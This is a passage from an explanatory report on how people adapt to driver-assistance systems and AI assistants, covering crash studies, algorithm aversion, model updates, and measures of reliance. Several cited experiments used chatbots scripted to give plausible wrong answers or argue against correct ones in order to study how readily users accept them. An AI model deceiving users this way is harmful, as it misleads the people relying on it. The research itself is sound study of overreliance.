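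The volunteers drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds. In 72 cases they were too slow and the warnings escalated. Sixteen of these ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

Between the first week and the fourth, the number of initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often during the reminders and in the ten seconds before and after them. They also took their hands off again sooner once a reminder had stopped. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, describe this as learning the safeguard's sequence and discovering when it allows them to do something else. The fall in escalated warnings,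 taken alone, would have wrongly suggested that drivers were becoming much more attentive.

The safeguard was meant to keep the drivers watching the road, but they had learned to satisfy it by moving the wheel every so often, which they could do without looking at the road. About half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor, so even people who were holding the wheel had to learn to nudge it. The NTSB cites an extreme case from an earlier fatal crash in Williston, Florida, where Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and the sensor had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

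It is unclear how much danger this added. The risk of a crash rises the longer a driver looks away, so several short lapses may be safer than one long one. But if lapses come often enough, the moments of attention between them are too short to be useful. The researchers also looked mainly at the periods around the reminders, so they learned less about the rest of each drive.

Users of an AI assistant would probably treat a similar safeguard in the same way. Suppose a law firm requires staff to tick a box confirming that they have checked every case an assistant cites. Staff will soon tick the box without checking, so the firm will learn very little from counting the ticks. Mueller and colleagues conclude more hopefully from their results that people who learn a system's constraints this precisely could also learn safer habits from a better safeguard. For example, the firm could ask staff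 to quote a sentence from each judgment that supports the point it is cited for. That would be harder to do without opening the case, unless staff started asking the assistant for the sentence.

Relying on a system for years may also weaken the skills people need to supervise it. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) reports how 60 Australian drivers said they had changed since getting cars with driver assistance. Many said they relied heavily on parking sensors and cameras and had lost confidence in parking without them. One man said that when a garage lent him and his wife a car without a camera, she couldn't reverse into a space as she used to. These are people's own accounts, mostly of simpler systems than Autopilot, and some participants had hardly used the features in their cars. Still, they raise the possibility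 that users who stop checking an assistant will find it hard to start again if it gets worse.

### What happened to crashes

Partial automation could cause crashes if drivers pay less attention, but it should also prevent some by keeping the car in its lane and at a distance from the one ahead. The best evidence on the net effect comes from older Nissan and BMW cars, for which American insurers and police have many years of records.

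The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an IIHS affiliate, examined insurance claims in 2021. Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles than Rogues without them, but adding partial automation brought no further reduction. In BMWs, the warning and braking features were associated with 13% fewer such claims, and adding adaptive cruise control brought the reduction to 25%. The cars with adaptive cruise control also had a better version of emergency braking, which may explain the larger reduction. Adding lane centring, which made the BMWs partly automated, brought no significant further benefit.

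Insurance claims don't record whether the system was on or where the accident happened. IIHS notes that a benefit on fast roads could go unnoticed among the many claims for minor low-speed bumps. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore studied the same models using police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She included only crashes that partial automation might prevent, in which a car hit the one ahead or left its lane unintentionally, and counted those on freeways and similar roads separately.

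On freeways, Nissan Rogues with partial automation had about a quarter fewer of both types of crash than Rogues with only the relevant crash-avoidance feature. Cicchino then made the same comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers rarely use partial automation and the lane centring works only behind another vehicle.

| Crashes of Nissan Rogues with partial automation, compared with Rogues that had only crash-avoidance features | Freeways and similar roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
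|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Leaving the lane unintentionally | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

The apparent benefit was at least as large where the system was hardly ever on, so something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible. Better headlights are one plausible explanation. On freeways in the dark, Rogues with partial automation left their lane 43% less often than Rogues with lane departure prevention alone, a larger difference than in daylight. Cicchino found from Nissan's marketing materials that the cars with partial automation were more likely to have headlights rated "acceptable" instead of "poor". In other IIHS research, acceptable headlights reduced single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%. That is well short of 43%, but the 43% estimate is very imprecise, and the true figure could be as low as 6%. Nobody has tested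 the headlight explanation directly, and Cicchino couldn't identify which individual cars had the better headlights. People who paid extra for partial automation may also have been more careful drivers.

Another possible explanation is that owners with partial automation did more of their driving on freeways, and so had fewer crashes on slow roads because they spent less time there. Cicchino knew roughly how many miles the cars had travelled but not on which roads. If those owners did drive more on freeways, the comparison would make the system look better than it is on slow roads and worse than it is on freeways. More freeway driving wouldn't explain the larger difference after dark, unless those owners also drove less at night.

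The BMWs with partial automation had an estimated 11% fewer lane-departure crashes than those with lane departure prevention alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a margin of error from 32% fewer to 17% more. Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes and concluded that people should treat it as a convenience.

These results don't show that it is harmless either. They compare cars that have the system with cars that don't, and many drivers seldom switch it on. In one trial, drivers used Volvo's Pilot Assist for 8 to 20% of their freeway miles on average, depending on the version. Suppose BMW drivers used theirs for 20%, and the system made them 50% more likely to crash while it was on. Their overall crash rate on freeways would rise by only 10%, which is within the margin of error. If the system instead halved that risk, the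 overall rate would fall by 10%, also within the margin. Studies of AI assistants have the same problem when they compare employees with and without access but don't record who used the assistant and for what.

Partial automation could have no net effect for two reasons. It may prevent some crashes while inattentive drivers cause about as many, so that adaptation cancels the benefit. Or it may prevent very few crashes in the first place, because emergency braking and lane departure prevention already deal with most of those it could help with, often using similar sensors. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know how the system would affect crashes if drivers stayed attentive. The cars in both studies are also early designs, and newer systems may do better.

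Automation can have a much clearer result when nobody has to supervise it. In July 2026, IIHS reported that Waymo's driverless cars had crash rates 68% lower than those of human drivers. But Waymo's technology is very different from Nissan's or BMW's, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from removing the inattentive supervisor.

### Two fatal crashes

Crash investigations can show in detail what a driver was doing when supervision failed. The NTSB investigated two crashes that happened in early 2024 and involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways while a camera monitors where they are looking. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away. The crashes killed three people, all drivers of other vehicles. NTSB (2026) concluded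 that overreliance on the automation had contributed to both crashes.

In San Antonio, the Ford's driver was looking for directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The stopped Honda was visible for about 12 seconds, and another driver had just swerved around it. The Ford's driver looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, and his last glance ahead lasted a fifth of a second. The camera system alerted him twice in those 30 seconds, but it did so only after he had looked away for five continuous seconds, and even a brief glance at the road reset the timer. As with the Tesla's steering sensor, a driver could meet the system's requirement without seeing what was ahead.

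The evidence for adaptation is fairly good in this case. The man had bought the car new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles and seemed to understand how BlueCruise worked. Investigating a single crash cannot establish what he would have done in an ordinary car, where people also look at navigation screens. But looking away half the time is much harder while steering by hand at 75 mph.

The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence. The driver had an estimated blood alcohol level about twice the legal limit, was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and was probably using her phone. Investigators couldn't determine how familiar she was with BlueCruise. They also found a second gap in the safeguard. A photograph from the car's camera showed her holding what looked like a phone above the steering wheel. When investigators had another person look at a phone in the same position, the system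 recorded that person's eyes as on the road.

The NTSB recommended that Ford's system add up short glances away from the road and tell the road from an object held in front of it. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, already has stricter criteria. One is that the system detects when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds out of thirty, and only a two-second look ahead resets the count. Drivers will learn this rule too, but they will have to watch the road for longer to satisfy it.

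Both drivers also depended on a system with a limit that Ford hadn't clearly explained. To avoid sudden braking for bridges and signs, Ford designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. The owner's manual gave general warnings but didn't mention this. NHTSA, which puts the threshold at 62 mph, began its own investigation in April 2024 and expanded it in January 2025. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) reports a pattern of complaints from Ford owners whose cars had failed to slow for a stopped or slow-moving vehicle. Many hadn't expected this and had to brake hard. The agency was still investigating in June 2025, when it sent Ford *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025).

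Ford, quoted in CarPro's *NTSB cites driver inattention in BlueCruise fatal crashes*, responded that NTSB had found no quality defects or equipment failures. That is consistent with the rest of the evidence, because a system can work as designed and still need its supervisor just when that person, used to it working well, has looked away. A general warning that the system may fail doesn't help people decide when to watch more closely, and neither does telling users only that an AI assistant "can make mistakes".

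### Keeping the driver involved

Instead of catching inattentive drivers, a system can give drivers something to do. Some systems stay on when the driver makes small steering adjustments, while others stop steering and may have to be switched on again. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (IIHS, 2024) describes Mueller's survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems stayed on when the driver steered within the lane, but General Motors' and Tesla's did not.

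The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. On an empty road, the two groups were about equally likely to say they would have a hand on the wheel. But when the video showed a pickup truck with a trailer travelling right at the edge of the next lane, owners whose systems stayed on were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would pass it hands-free. When the truck had been weaving in and out of its lane, they were 48% less likely.

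Most owners believed their system stayed on when they steered, whether or not it did. The design therefore seems to have influenced them more through habit than through their knowledge of it. Mueller suggests that people become reluctant to intervene if they have to reactivate the system each time. An assistant that rewrites a whole document whenever the user corrects one sentence might discourage corrections for the same reason.

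People in this survey calmly watched a video and said what they would do, which may not match what they would do while driving. In the Volvo and Tesla studies, people who presumably knew they should watch the road often didn't. Owners had also chosen their cars, and drivers who like to stay involved may prefer certain manufacturers. Each group included one manufacturer whose system allowed hands-free driving and one whose system didn't, so that difference alone is unlikely to explain the result. But with only two manufacturers in each group, almost any other difference between the manufacturers could explain it.

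The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), which found that when drivers share the steering with the system, it keeps to the centre of the lane less precisely but drivers are more engaged. According to the NTSB, this is because drivers can feel the imperfection, which discourages them from relying on the system too much. Removing the imperfection would improve the steering but might make drivers supervise it less well. A flaw has this benefit only if it is both harmless and easy to notice, and the references an AI assistant invents are usually neither.

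### Where the comparison with AI assistants fails

A driver may have only a few seconds to notice a failure and respond. Someone reading an assistant's answer can usually check it later, so a brief lapse of attention matters much less. But a driver who looks up will usually see a hazard such as a stopped car, while a user can study an invented reference for a long time without noticing anything wrong, and has to look it up elsewhere to check it. Over-reliance on an assistant is therefore more often a decision that checking isn't worth the effort than a failure to stay alert. The difference shrinks when an assistant acts on its own, for example by sending emails or changing files, because the user may have to step in before it finishes.

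Drivers also find out about many failures immediately. The Ford owners who had to brake hard learned something about their cars that wasn't in the manual, and Tesla drivers adapted to the constant reminders within weeks. Users of most AI assistants get no such feedback when they accept a false answer. The car studies are a reason to expect users to check a reliable assistant less as they gain experience with it, but they can't be used to predict how quickly.

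Finally, drivers risk their own lives, which users of an assistant rarely do. Drivers may be less exposed than the people around them, since both Ford drivers survived with minor injuries. But inattention at 70 mph can still kill the driver, and many drivers looked away anyway. Users who risk only an embarrassing correction, or whose mistakes harm someone else, may relax even more readily. However, unlike drivers, who can't predict when they will come upon a stopped car, users often know beforehand how much an error would matter, so they can check a drug dose carefully and a birthday poem not at all.

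## Finding out what users learn from the errors they see

Users see only some of an AI assistant's errors and have to guess from those what it will get wrong next. The value of a fix depends partly on how strongly users react to the errors they see. If a few visible errors discourage people from using the assistant, removing those errors could increase use a lot. If people barely react, use will stay about the same, and most of the adaptation will come from changes in how they check the assistant's answers.

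### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Psychologists studied this reaction well before chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people forecast either how well business students would do or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts, and people's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for students and 90–97% larger for airline passengers. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own.

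People who had seen the model's forecasts alongside the true results were less likely to choose it. The 741 people who had seen both the model and a person perform were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better. In all four studies that tested this, seeing the model's errors reduced confidence in the model, while seeing a person's larger errors reduced confidence in the person in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion. It is a form of under-reliance, because every participant would have done better, on average, by choosing the model.

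In experiments published in 2019, people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, a pattern called algorithm appreciation. This result does not contradict the 2015 studies, because people may favour an algorithm until they see it fail. In those studies, participants who hadn't seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in human forecasts.

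Dietvorst and colleagues repeated their airline study with 1,036 people and got the same result. Most later researchers have studied a related question, whether people prefer AI or humans in general. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. If one person rated an AI and another rated a human doing the same job, the human would get the higher rating about 56% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues also argue that the aversion depends heavily on context, is changing fast and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. MIT Sloan describes another analysis, of more than 160 studies, which found that people preferred AI for tasks, such as forecasting a product's sales, where they thought it more capable than humans and nobody needed personal treatment.

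Results still differ between individual experiments. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) found that people judged an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than identical human ones, but that this depended on which of the two the researchers presented as the conventional choice. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no aversion when people evaluated answers to economics questions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants followed advice from a language model 83% of the time and from another person 65% of the time. We therefore can't assume that users will abandon an assistant after seeing it fail. To estimate the effect on safety, we need to know how much their use changes with the number of errors they see.

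### Bidding for the use of an AI tool

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. Each group saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants guessed beforehand whether each attempt would succeed, which kept them paying attention, and saw a summary of the results at the end.

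They then bid to use the tool themselves on a series of new diagrams. For each diagram, they stated the most they would pay for an attempt, out of a sum that was the same for everyone. The computer drew a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant paid the price, wrote a prompt and received $0.50 if the tool drew the right diagram. If the bid was lower, the participant paid nothing and couldn't use the tool.

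Under these rules, people do best by bidding exactly what they think an attempt is worth, because the bid decides whether they buy but not what they pay. Suppose an attempt is worth $0.30 to someone. Bidding $0.20 would make them miss a bargain if the price turned out to be $0.25, and bidding $0.40 would make them overpay if it turned out to be $0.35. A bid is better evidence than a survey answer because participants can lose money by misstating what an attempt is worth to them.

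If the success rate participants had seen were also their chance of winning, an attempt would be worth that rate multiplied by $0.50.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Value of an attempt at that success rate | Mean bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the value falls by 44% and the mean bid by 22%, so people responded to errors only about half as much as this simple calculation implies.

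The comparison is only suggestive, because participants wrote their own prompts after watching attempts that used a hypothetical other person's prompts. They may have blamed that person for some of the failures, or doubted that they could do as well themselves. They also saw no results until the end of the study, so they couldn't correct a bad guess.

A muted response can also be sensible, since ten attempts are not much evidence. A participant might start out expecting the tool to work half the time and give that expectation as much weight as ten attempts. After seeing one error in ten attempts, they should expect 70% success, and after seeing five, 50%. The value of an attempt would then fall from $0.35 to $0.25, or by 29%, which is close to the fall in the bids.

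We can use the bids to estimate roughly how much extra use might offset a fix. Suppose a fix reduces a tool's failures from five in ten to one in ten, and use rises in proportion to the bids, from 0.21 to 0.27, or by 29%. Errors per use fall by 80% and total errors by 74%, so f is about −0.07, and the extra use would cancel very little of the benefit. But each group saw only one error rate, so nobody in the experiment saw the tool improve. Participants also couldn't move on to more serious tasks or decide how carefully to check, and changes in either could make f much lower.

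Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complex ones, because failing at something easy is surprising. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a similar earlier finding, that people underestimate a detector's reliability after it fails on images that look easy to a human. In the bidding experiment, though, the mean bid was $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones. That difference could easily be chance, but the true effect could still be as large as about four cents. Participants' ratings of AI's usefulness did fall slightly more after errors on simple diagrams, and those who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after seeing five errors on simple diagrams than after seeing five on complex ones. This last pattern comes from an exploratory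 analysis, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

### What users need in order to rely selectively

Users who respond to errors by using the assistant a little less for everything lose some of its benefits and keep most of its risks. They would be better off relying on it less for the kinds of tasks it tends to get wrong, but they can do this only if its errors follow a pattern they can learn and they find out when it was wrong.

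The average bids can't show whether participants in the diagram experiment were selective. Someone who had seen the tool fail only on complex diagrams might bid $0.40 for simple ones and $0.10 for complex ones, while someone who hadn't learned the pattern might bid $0.25 for both. If each kind came up equally often, both people would average $0.25. A study of selective reliance has to compare the tasks people give the assistant with the tasks it does well.

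Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju came closer to doing this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026). They told 240 people that the same AI would help them with three kinds of task, and scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants did ten tasks of each kind. For each task, they chose whether to answer alone or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of getting the next one right.

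Participants adjusted their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but too slowly. Biswas and colleagues first asked each person how much one success or failure would change their estimate, and used the answer to infer how firmly they held it. They then calculated how far the estimate should move after each answer from the AI. For example, someone who thinks the AI is right 60% of the time, and holds that view as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers, should drop to 54% after a wrong answer. Participants typically moved about half as far, which in this case would leave them at 57%.

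They also carried their expectations from one task to the next. For every ten points higher someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it three or four points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational and think people should start each task afresh. That seems too strict, because a system that does well at one thing is often good at others. In this study, however, the AI's accuracy on one task didn't predict its accuracy on another, and many users of real assistants are in a similar position. Someone who has only used an assistant to tidy up emails may start with too much confidence in its tax advice. The older *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated even after they have seen evidence that they aren't.

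*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise. Each person estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. They revised it more often after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one. A model trained on these responses predicted an average revision rate of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

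Vafa and colleagues also explain how a better assistant can do more harm. One assistant can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. The second is at least as good as the first at everything. But users who see the first assistant's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will make no mistakes. Users who see the second solve a multivariable problem will probably assume it can do all of mathematics. If they give it a hundred questions of each kind, it will get all the single-variable ones wrong.

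To see whether this happened with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared the answers of eight models with what people would expect of them. GPT-4 matched expectations best when wrong and right answers counted equally, but came last when wrong answers counted far more. The second result is weak, because the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and the expectations came from the trained model instead of from users of those eight systems. All eight are also old now. But the reasoning does not depend on those scores. A fix that makes an assistant impressive at one task may expose users to more errors in tasks they think are similar.

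Even an easy pattern doesn't help people who never find out that they were wrong. Jones and colleagues had students answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for particular answers. In the main comparison, students who learned the correct answer after each discussion followed an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Students who got no feedback followed the always-right assistant 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time.

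Feedback was not always enough either. In one experiment, students who had seen the assistant answer four out of four questions wrong rated it as wrong very often (5.6 on a scale of one to seven), but 61% still adopted its answer to the fifth question. The researchers had chosen a question that these students felt unsure about, and people tend to consult an assistant when they are unsure. The assistant was deliberately trying to mislead them, so ordinary errors may be less persuasive.

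Students relied heavily on the assistants from the start and cut back only when they had evidence of errors. Outside the laboratory, that evidence is often late or missing. A user sees immediately when code doesn't run, but bad dietary or career advice may take years to show any effect, and even then the user can't be sure that the advice was to blame. Users will therefore learn mostly about the errors that are easy to notice. If a developer fixes those and leaves the rest, users will lose the evidence that was keeping them careful.

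### When an update moves the errors

Users who have learned an assistant's weak spots may have to start again when the developer replaces the model. Bansal and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update can make a system more accurate but its users' decisions worse, if the new version makes mistakes where the old one was reliable. They used simple systems that gave advice on questions such as whether a product was defective.

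Suppose an assistant gives a pharmacist a hundred answers a week, twenty of them about children's doses. It makes ten errors, all about children's doses. The pharmacist has noticed this, so they check those twenty answers and catch all ten errors. An update cuts the errors to five, but they are spread over the other eighty answers. The pharmacist still checks only the children's doses, finds nothing wrong, and acts on all five errors.

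The harm rises because the pharmacist behaves exactly as before. The calculation of f has to account for this, since the expected effect of the update is more harm even though the error rate has halved. An evaluator who takes the expected effect from the error rate alone will wrongly attribute the added harm to the pharmacist's adaptation.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) reports that the joint performance of people and systems drops substantially after such an update, then returns to its old level as users relearn what the system can do. If the next update arrives before they finish relearning, they may never catch up. Users may also defer to the new version because they assume it is better than the old one.

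Language models do change in this way. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on whether their output met particular requirements. Performance held steady or improved in most cases but got worse in 22.9% of them. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. Large declines were nearly twice as common for requirements that the prompt left unstated, the ones users have come to take for granted.

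Users may not know when a chatbot has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to several chatbots every day for a month. On 27 September, Mistral's chatbot switched to a new version, which users saw mainly as a renamed menu option. The scores it gave presidential actions immediately moved 40% closer to the other chatbots' average and stayed there.

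When users do know, some of them start exploring again. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They had settled into fixed ways of phrasing requests by the end of their time with GPT-3.5, but with GPT-4 they varied their phrasing about as much as beginners do. This is encouraging, but these people had chosen to switch, and the logs don't show whether they checked the answers.

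Users' comments about an update are a poor guide to what they have learned about its errors. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) found that comments became slightly more negative after OpenAI released GPT-5, and that complaints such as "used to work better" clustered around updates. But *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that people's impressions of a model changed with whether it met their expectations and how confident they had become in doing the task. Their actual performance made no significant difference. Users may therefore become warier of a better model, or relax with a worse one, because of what they had expected.

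*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of reactions on Reddit, recommends keeping established models available for a while after a new one is released. That would give someone like the pharmacist time to compare the two versions on familiar questions. None of these studies of language models measured the harm that concerned Bansal and colleagues. Measuring it would require following users through an update and counting the wrong answers they accept before and after.

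### Users' own workarounds

*Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined Reddit discussions of seven chatbots and found that reliability problems, such as false or inconsistent answers, made up an average of 61.3% of the risks that users reported. Users who run into these problems commonly work around them by rephrasing the question, asking it again, asking another model, asking the assistant to criticise its own answer, or no longer using it for certain tasks. The evidence that these habits work is thin and mostly indirect.

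Some evidence suggests that rephrasing helps when it means stating what the answer must contain. The declines in *What Prompts Don't Say* were less common for requirements that the prompt stated. But models, especially smaller ones, met each requirement less reliably when the prompt included more of them, so users should probably state only the few that matter most. This research concerned the form and content of the output, and it doesn't show that rephrasing a question makes a false answer less likely.

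Asking an assistant the same question twice can expose errors that vary between attempts, but not errors it makes every time, and the repetition may make the user more confident in those. If an assistant gives ten wrong answers and repeats seven of them when asked again, asking twice exposes three errors and appears to confirm the other seven. People seem to use consistency as a sign of truth. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites research in which people looking up information were largely sensitive to whether a model's answers were consistent, and less so to whether they were correct.

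A second model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share some errors. Their agreement can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. For example, Mistral's judgements of presidential actions agreed with those of other chatbots much more in October than in mid-September, although the questions were the same and had no correct answers.

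When users ask an assistant to criticise its answer, they have to judge whether the criticism is sound, and an assistant can argue well for either side. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, an assistant was right four times in a row and then argued against a correct answer. Of the students who had given that answer, 96% abandoned it. A persuasive objection is therefore weak evidence that anything was wrong. Criticism is more useful when it points to something the user can check elsewhere, such as a date or a line in a contract.

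Avoiding the assistant for a task is the only one of these habits certain to prevent its errors on that task. But users also lose its correct answers, and evidence that people have trouble generalising from one task to another suggests they will often avoid the wrong tasks. Users who rely on an assistant too much may eventually see an error that changes their minds, but those who have stopped using it for a task won't see it improve there and may keep avoiding it long after the flaw is gone.

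## Measuring whether users catch the errors that remain

Researchers can't easily observe how many errors users catch after a fix, because someone who checks a wrong answer badly and accepts it looks much like someone who never checked. They therefore often plant errors, so they know which answers are wrong and can see what people do with each one.

### What each measure misses

The simplest measure, stated trust, can rank users from most to least trusting but can't show how many wrong answers they accept.

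Agreement, the share of a user's final answers that match the assistant's, at least measures behaviour, but it includes answers the user would have given anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that we can't infer reliance when a user's first answer already matches the assistant's.

Many researchers ask people to answer a question, show them the AI's advice and let them answer again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the "switch fraction" as the share of initial disagreements in which the user adopts the system's answer. For numerical estimates, Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar measure, weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the AI's. Someone who first guesses 100, sees the AI suggest 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway. Neither measure shows whether the change made the answer better or worse.

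Researchers can also measure checking directly by logging whether users open a source, watch a video or run a search. These logs show effort, but not whether users understood what they found. They also miss users who spot an error from memory.

### Two figures instead of one

Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions, sees an AI's answers, and then answers again. The user's first answers match the AI's on 50 questions, 45 of which both get right, and the user keeps all 50 answers. On another 40 questions only the AI is right, and the user switches to its answer on 30 of them. On the remaining ten only the user is right, and the user keeps the right answer on four.

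The user's useful reliance is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and their resistance to error is 4 out of 10, or 40%. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas for both. The formulas come from Schemmer and colleagues, who call the two measures relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The table compares this user with a more sceptical one and one who accepts everything.

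| | First user | Sceptical user | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful reliance | 75% (30 of 40) | 65% (26 of 40) | 100% (40 of 40) |
| Resistance to error | 40% (4 of 10) | 80% (8 of 10) | 0% (0 of 10) |
| Switch fraction | 72% | 56% | 100% |
| Agreement with the AI | 86% | 78% | 100% |
| Overall accuracy | 79% | 79% | 85% |

All three would have scored 55% alone, so judged only by accuracy, the AI would count as a success in each case. The first two users would also look equal, although one abandoned six correct answers and the other only two, and the user who catches no errors would rank above both. Overall accuracy hides resistance to error because the AI corrects the user four times as often as it misleads them. As assistants improve, they make fewer errors, so resistance affects overall accuracy even less. It also becomes harder to measure, because an assistant that is wrong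 1% of the time makes only about ten errors in a thousand answers.

Users with low resistance to error can still be making the best choice available to them. When this AI and its users disagree, the AI is right 80% of the time, so a user who can't tell good advice from bad will be right most often by always accepting the AI's answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore compares people with the best result they could get by combining their own information with the AI's. The best choice also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If accepting a wrong answer does more than four times the harm of rejecting a right one, the same user would do better to ignore the AI whenever they disagree.

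Asking for a first answer makes people think before they see the advice, which most users of an assistant don't do, so the design probably makes them look more resistant than they are. It also doesn't suit tasks where the user has no initial answer, such as finding references, or long conversations in which users accept some of what the assistant writes and change the rest. Researchers also disagree about what to call some outcomes. If the user and the AI are both wrong and the user then finds the right answer, that counts as appropriate reliance, as beneficial under-reliance or as a case to leave out, depending on which of the definitions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) is used. Researchers should therefore publish the counts as well as the percentages.

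### Puzzles with a wrong answer supplied

Most of the recent experiments with planted errors compare people who have an assistant with people who don't, and control when the assistant is wrong. They don't ask participants to answer on their own before using the assistant.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people catch a chatbot's errors in three experiments with 1,372 people. Each person tried seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and could use or ignore a chatbot built on GPT-4o that was available beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation.

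In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a university laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8%. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

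Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. People without a chatbot also got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure of the harm, with wrong advice leading to about 14 fewer correct answers per hundred puzzles. If the chatbot affected answers only when people opened it, wrong advice led to about 27 fewer correct answers per hundred puzzles on which they opened it.

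When users catch few errors, checking less can do only limited additional harm. Suppose users catch only two of an assistant's ten errors, so eight get through. If a fix cuts the errors to four, at most four can get through, even if everyone stops checking. In that case, for the same amount of use, accepted errors would fall by 50% instead of the expected 60%, and f would be about −0.17. Checking less could do much more harm for the researcher who caught nine of ten invented references. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many errors users caught before the fix, and a sample of careless volunteers could make a fix look safer than it would be for careful professionals.

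### Videos that people could have watched

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) recorded whether people looked at the evidence. The researchers asked 917 people in Britain and the United States nine questions about news videos over three rounds. Some people had only the videos, and others also had an assistant that could process them. One group's assistant was helpful for two rounds, then began giving plausible wrong answers without warning.

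The researchers counted a passage as watched if someone viewed more than half of it before answering. In the last round, people with the deceiving assistant skipped the relevant passage for 45% of the questions about short videos and 60% of those about longer ones. When they skipped it, their accuracy was only about 20%, roughly 30 percentage points lower than that of people who skipped it and had no assistant. Among people who watched the passage, the deceiving assistant reduced accuracy by only 5 to 9 points. Watching probably protected them, but they chose to watch, so they may have been more careful or more suspicious to begin with.

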